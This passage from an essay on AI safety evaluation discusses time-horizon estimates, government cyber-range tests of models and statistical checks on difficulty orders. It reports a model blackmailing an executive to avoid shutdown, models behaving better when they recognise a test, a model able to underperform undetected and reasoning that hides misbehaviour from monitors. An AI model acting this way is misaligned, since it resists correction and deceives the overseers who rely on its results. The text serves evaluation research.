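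A model's position on the scale is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and many of their human times were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would matter little for forecasting progress, but it could lead someone to wrongly conclude that a model is below a safety threshold of, say, 20 hours, because the true horizon of a model measured at 12 hours could be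 28.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model's failure on a 50-hour task is only weak evidence about a model released half a year later.

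### Cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a different series of tests. The lower tests are separate hacking tasks in four levels, which AISI describes by human experience. Apprentice tasks are for people with less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically need ten years or more. The tests above these use *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

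The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

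The order within this range is close to nesting, because AISI arranges the weaknesses in a sequence, and a model that takes over the network has normally completed the earlier stages. This kind of order makes failures easy to misread. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which was built to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers and never reached the industrial stage.

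The warning was soon justified. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports later tests in which Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, so ranking the ranges by number of steps would have put them in the wrong order for this model. AISI had also found that performance on the ranges was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Failure under one token budget is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a larger budget would fail.

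Results on the separate tasks imperfectly predict results on the ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates on expert tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts. Those differences are small enough to be chance. In a clearer case, The Decoder reports that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 separate tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. This doesn't violate monotonicity, which doesn't guarantee that a model that passes easy tasks will pass hard ones. But a safety rule that used only the separate tasks would have treated DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 as equally dangerous.

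The hardest range is Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of ability, but the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the success rate is still only 78 percent.

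The order predicts that a model that solves Zero Energy, the harder test, can also solve The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this prediction, since The Decoder reports that it had the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison, and it then failed Zero Energy. That comparison can't refute the order, because monotonicity allows a model to pass the easier test and fail the harder one. Running Zero Energy on models that fail The Last Ones, and running The Last Ones many times on models that solve Zero Energy, would be more informative.

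A model could succeed on the harder range and fail on the easier one, because a well-defended network doesn't contain a weakly defended one. The two may run different software, and a model could know one much better than the other. AISI's conclusion doesn't depend on the order of the ranges. AISI reports that the models compromised a more secure network without help, which supports OpenAI's rating of both models at its highest level of cyber risk. The result may not apply to some real companies, whose networks are harder to compromise than Zero Energy. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

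The security firm Irregular also groups its tests by difficulty in advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These totals don't show whether Astra solved all 34 that Sol did, or whether either model solved a challenge in a harder group while failing one in an easier group. Irregular could answer both questions from its results for each challenge.

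### When a model recognizes the test

Everything so far assumes that a model tries equally hard and behaves the same way on every test, but models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asking which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

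Recognizing a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

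The model's belief may not have caused this gap. The model formed its own view in each run, and whatever led it to decide the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely. An experiment that varied only the clues that the situation was a test would separate these two explanations. Still, a gap this large is a reason to doubt a good result from any test that a model could easily recognize as one.

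Severe tests may be especially easy to identify, because ordinary work seldom involves a convenient secret and a threat of shutdown in the same afternoon. This can reverse an order that would otherwise hold. Suppose a model that believes it is in real use misbehaves in 20 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of mild ones, and that it misbehaves in 1 percent of either when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of the severe tests, its failure rate on them is

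0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

If it recognizes only 20 percent of the mild tests, its failure rate on those is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

The model now looks safer on the severe test than on the mild one. An evaluator who treats 2.9 percent as an upper limit for ordinary use would underestimate the true rate of 10 percent by more than a factor of three.

Inability arguments have a similar weakness. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could fail the easy tasks on purpose, and its failure would then be no evidence about the hard ones. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when under pressure to do so, which means that OpenAI's monitors can't rule out that Astra has done this by its own choice, though the finding isn't evidence that it has. Person-fit statistics can sometimes detect a model that changes its behavior on only some items.

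Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 coding tasks. Serious flags fell by half in that simulation, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depended on reading that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehavior that was harder to see.

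### How to test an order

An evaluator can find out how far to trust a difficulty order by running the tests it would let them skip. Before seeing any results, they write down the rule that ranks the cases. They then pair each hard case with one that the rule ranks as easier, drawn at random from the cases of interest. For a stress test, those cases should include realistic requests from ordinary use. The evaluator runs both cases in every pair, whatever the result of the first.

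The number of pairs depends on which inference they want to check. To check whether a hard pass implies an easy pass, they count easy failures among the hard passes. If there are none in *n* independent hard passes, the 95 percent upper bound on the reversal rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 1 percent for *n* = 300. Three reversals in 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6 percent. A model that passes 60 percent of hard cases needs about 500 pairs to produce 300 hard passes. To check an inability argument, the evaluator counts hard passes among the easy failures instead. If the model fails 15 percent of easy cases, collecting 300 failures takes about 2,000 pairs.

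The passes must also be independent. Suppose the 300 hard passes come from 30 scenarios, each worded in ten slightly different ways, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike. The evaluator then has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest this is a realistic problem. Running more scenarios is usually better than running the same ones again.

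When a model passes a hard case but fails an easier one, the failure may be bad luck, or the supposedly easier case may be harder for that model. To find out which, the evaluator runs both cases again, say 20 times each, and excludes the original runs because the pair was selected for their surprising result. If the easy case fails all 20 times and the hard one never fails, the order is wrong for that pair. If the easy case fails twice and the hard one four times, the first result was probably chance. The safety estimate should include both kinds of failure because either can harm a user. The consistency score also combines them.

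With several levels of difficulty, the evaluator can also fit a monotone curve, meaning the closest curve to the data that never falls as difficulty rises. Suppose a model fails 2, 6, 4, 10 and 30 of 100 runs at five levels. The second and third rates are out of order, so the fit replaces both with their average, which gives 2, 5, 5, 10 and 30 percent. The fitted curve is monotone whatever the data, so the evaluator has to compare it with the raw rates. Here the drop from 6 to 4 percent is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. With 1,000 runs at each level, the same drop would be about twice its standard error, and the evaluator would need to examine the order of the levels more closely.

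The 1 percent bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the 300. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the exceptions, a later version of the model, or a kind of request that wasn't in the pool. A rare exception can also easily be missing from the sample.

For dangerous abilities, part of the order can't be tested. An evaluator can compare separate hacking tasks with The Last Ones, and The Last Ones with Zero Energy, but can't run the attack on the real power grid. The comparison between the hardest proxy and the real attack has to rest on an argument about what the attack requires, however thoroughly the evaluator checks the proxies for reversals.
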